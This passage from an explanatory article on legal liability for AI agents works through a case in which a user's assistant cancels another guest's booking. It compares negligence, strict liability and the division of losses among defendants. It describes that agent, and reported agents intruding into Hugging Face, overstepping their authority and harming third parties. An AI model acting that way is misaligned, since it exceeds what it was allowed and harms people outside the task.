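Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers Ben, who used the assistant, as well as the AI companies, but it doesn't make any of them automatically liable. Clara would still have to prove her case, and each defendant could still argue that it didn't cause the loss, couldn't have foreseen it, or was less at fault than somebody else.

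The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. This approach works only if victims can win under existing law, and Weil's warning and Clara's difficulties suggest that they often can't. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

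Three proposals in Congress would fill different gaps:

| Proposal | Main rule | Effect on a case like Clara's |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act | Consumers' agents would need limited, revocable authorisation from the user and would have to keep records | She could find out more easily what Ben had authorised |
| Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill | Developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills | It might help if a court saw the cancellation as hacking |
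| Representative Lori Trahan's draft | Developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care | She might not have to prove that the developer was careless |

The Regulatory Review reports that the AI AGENT Act would also have NIST identify technical standards for authentication between agents and online platforms. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

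### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Trahan's draft would apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to adopt this rule on their own if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

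Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives a fuller defence of negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that negligence better accounts for the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. Suppose a model produces €100 million of benefits, of which the developer keeps €20 million, and causes €30 million of harm despite reasonable care. Society gains €70 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose €10 million and might withdraw the model. Under negligence, the developer would keep the model available, and the victims would bear the €30 million.

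That result is efficient but hard on the victims. Once the developer has met the standard of care, it also has no reason to look for a less harmful way to offer the same service. And the example assumes a court can tell whether the developer took reasonable care, which is difficult when only the developer understands its training methods.

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways to help victims. First, developers would owe a wider duty when a model causes financial or emotional harm by behaving much like a person who commits a serious wrong. Second, a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

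Both changes could help Clara. A person who knowingly deleted her booking to take the rooms would have wronged her, so she could argue that the developer should be liable for a model that did the same. The first change would address the problem that her loss is purely financial, and the second would address her lack of evidence about the model's training. But a court might decide that cancelling a booking isn't serious enough.

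Ramakrishnan's main worry about liability applies under either rule. A developer that investigates its model and reports what it finds may be supplying evidence to people who want to sue it. The public relies heavily on developers to find new risks, so a law that discourages them from looking could make everyone less safe. In 2026 Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for harmful actions by its models and published the results. A company mainly concerned about lawsuits might have searched less or not published what it found.

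This discouragement is stronger under negligence, because a developer that knew about a danger and failed to act looks careless. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the money whether or not it knew, and early discovery could help it avoid further claims. Strict liability would not remove the discouragement entirely, because published findings could still help victims prove that the model caused their loss.

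Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that government bodies or neutral experts must check whether developers are investigating risks properly. This is a stronger objection to the White House's position than to Trahan's. Strict liability can be combined with compulsory outside checks, whereas relying on lawsuits alone lets developers decide how thoroughly to investigate risks.

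Herbosch sees less need for change. According to The Regulatory Review, he proposes treating substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, so that courts could use familiar product liability rules. He also compares the difficulty of proving causation in AI cases to that in medical malpractice cases, where courts already have to separate a doctor's mistake from other causes. But familiar rules would not help Clara if they exclude purely financial losses.

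Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI and his co-authors would impose legal duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily making them legal persons. They want developers to design agents for high-stakes work to refuse to break the law. This might prevent some harm, but an agent has no money, so a victim would still need a person or company to pay.

### Dividing a loss between several careless parties

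When several parties were careless, a court generally considers how far each fell short of reasonable care and how much its conduct contributed to the loss. Courts have no formula for dividing liability and little experience of doing so in cases involving AI agents. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that leading AI developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. In Clara's case, the missing check is a strong reason for the booking software's supplier to bear the largest share.

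Suppose the court blames the supplier for 45% of Clara's €1,000 loss, the assistant's provider for 30% and Ben for 15%. It assigns the last 10% to Clara because she ignored an email about the cancellation while cheaper rooms were still available. The assistant's provider then goes bankrupt and pays nothing.

Under **joint and several liability**, Clara can collect the full €900 from any careless defendant, which must then recover the others' shares from them. Under **proportionate liability**, each defendant owes her only its own share. The table shows who finally bears the loss if the solvent defendants divide the missing €300 according to their blame.

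| Party | Share of blame | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking software's supplier | 45% | €675 | €450 |
| Assistant's provider | 30% | €0 | €0 |
| Ben | 15% | €225 | €150 |
| Clara | 10% | €100 | €400 |

The choice therefore determines who bears the risk that a start-up can't pay. Joint liability protects Clara, but it encourages claimants to pursue the richest defendant. A large model developer with 5% of the blame might have to pay the whole claim and then try to recover 95% of it from smaller companies.

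Australian law generally uses proportionate liability when carelessness causes financial loss, so the stranger in the gym case might have had to pursue each party separately. California makes careless defendants jointly liable for financial losses but divides compensation for pain and suffering by fault. The EU's product liability directive makes all liable parties jointly liable to the victim.

Contracts can change how companies share the cost afterwards. The directive lets a manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component agree not to seek repayment from that company for a defect in the software. The small company would still be liable to the victim, so the agreement protects it only if the victim claims from the manufacturer.

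### The records a claimant needs

Clara starts with an email saying that somebody cancelled her booking. Other parties hold most of the evidence she needs.

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Login and cancellation log | The booking software's supplier | Which account deleted the booking, and whether the system checked its right to do so |
| Conversation and approvals | The assistant's provider | What Ben asked for, and whether he agreed to the cancellation |
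| Tool calls and model version | The assistant's provider | What the assistant sent, and which model was running |
| Test results and incident reports | The model developer | Whether it knew that the model took such shortcuts |
| Messages to Clara | The guesthouse | When she could first have limited her loss |

The outcome of a claim can depend on exact times. In the gym case, the conversation log and the booking log together should show whether the removal came before or after Andrew asked to move up the list.

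Clara should quickly write to all five parties and ask them to keep their records, which they may otherwise delete on their ordinary schedules. Public authorities also make such requests. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face.

Missing logs won't always help her. Under the EU directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. But the AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, and an ordinary booking assistant isn't one. MCP only recommends that clients keep a log. A provider that recorded nothing about Ben's assistant may therefore have broken no rule.

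Clara may not need to know why the model acted as it did. Lior compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the car's software. The booking log could support a similar inference in a claim against the supplier. If it shows that Ben's account cancelled Clara's booking, it also shows that the system let one customer cancel another's booking, whichever model sent the request.
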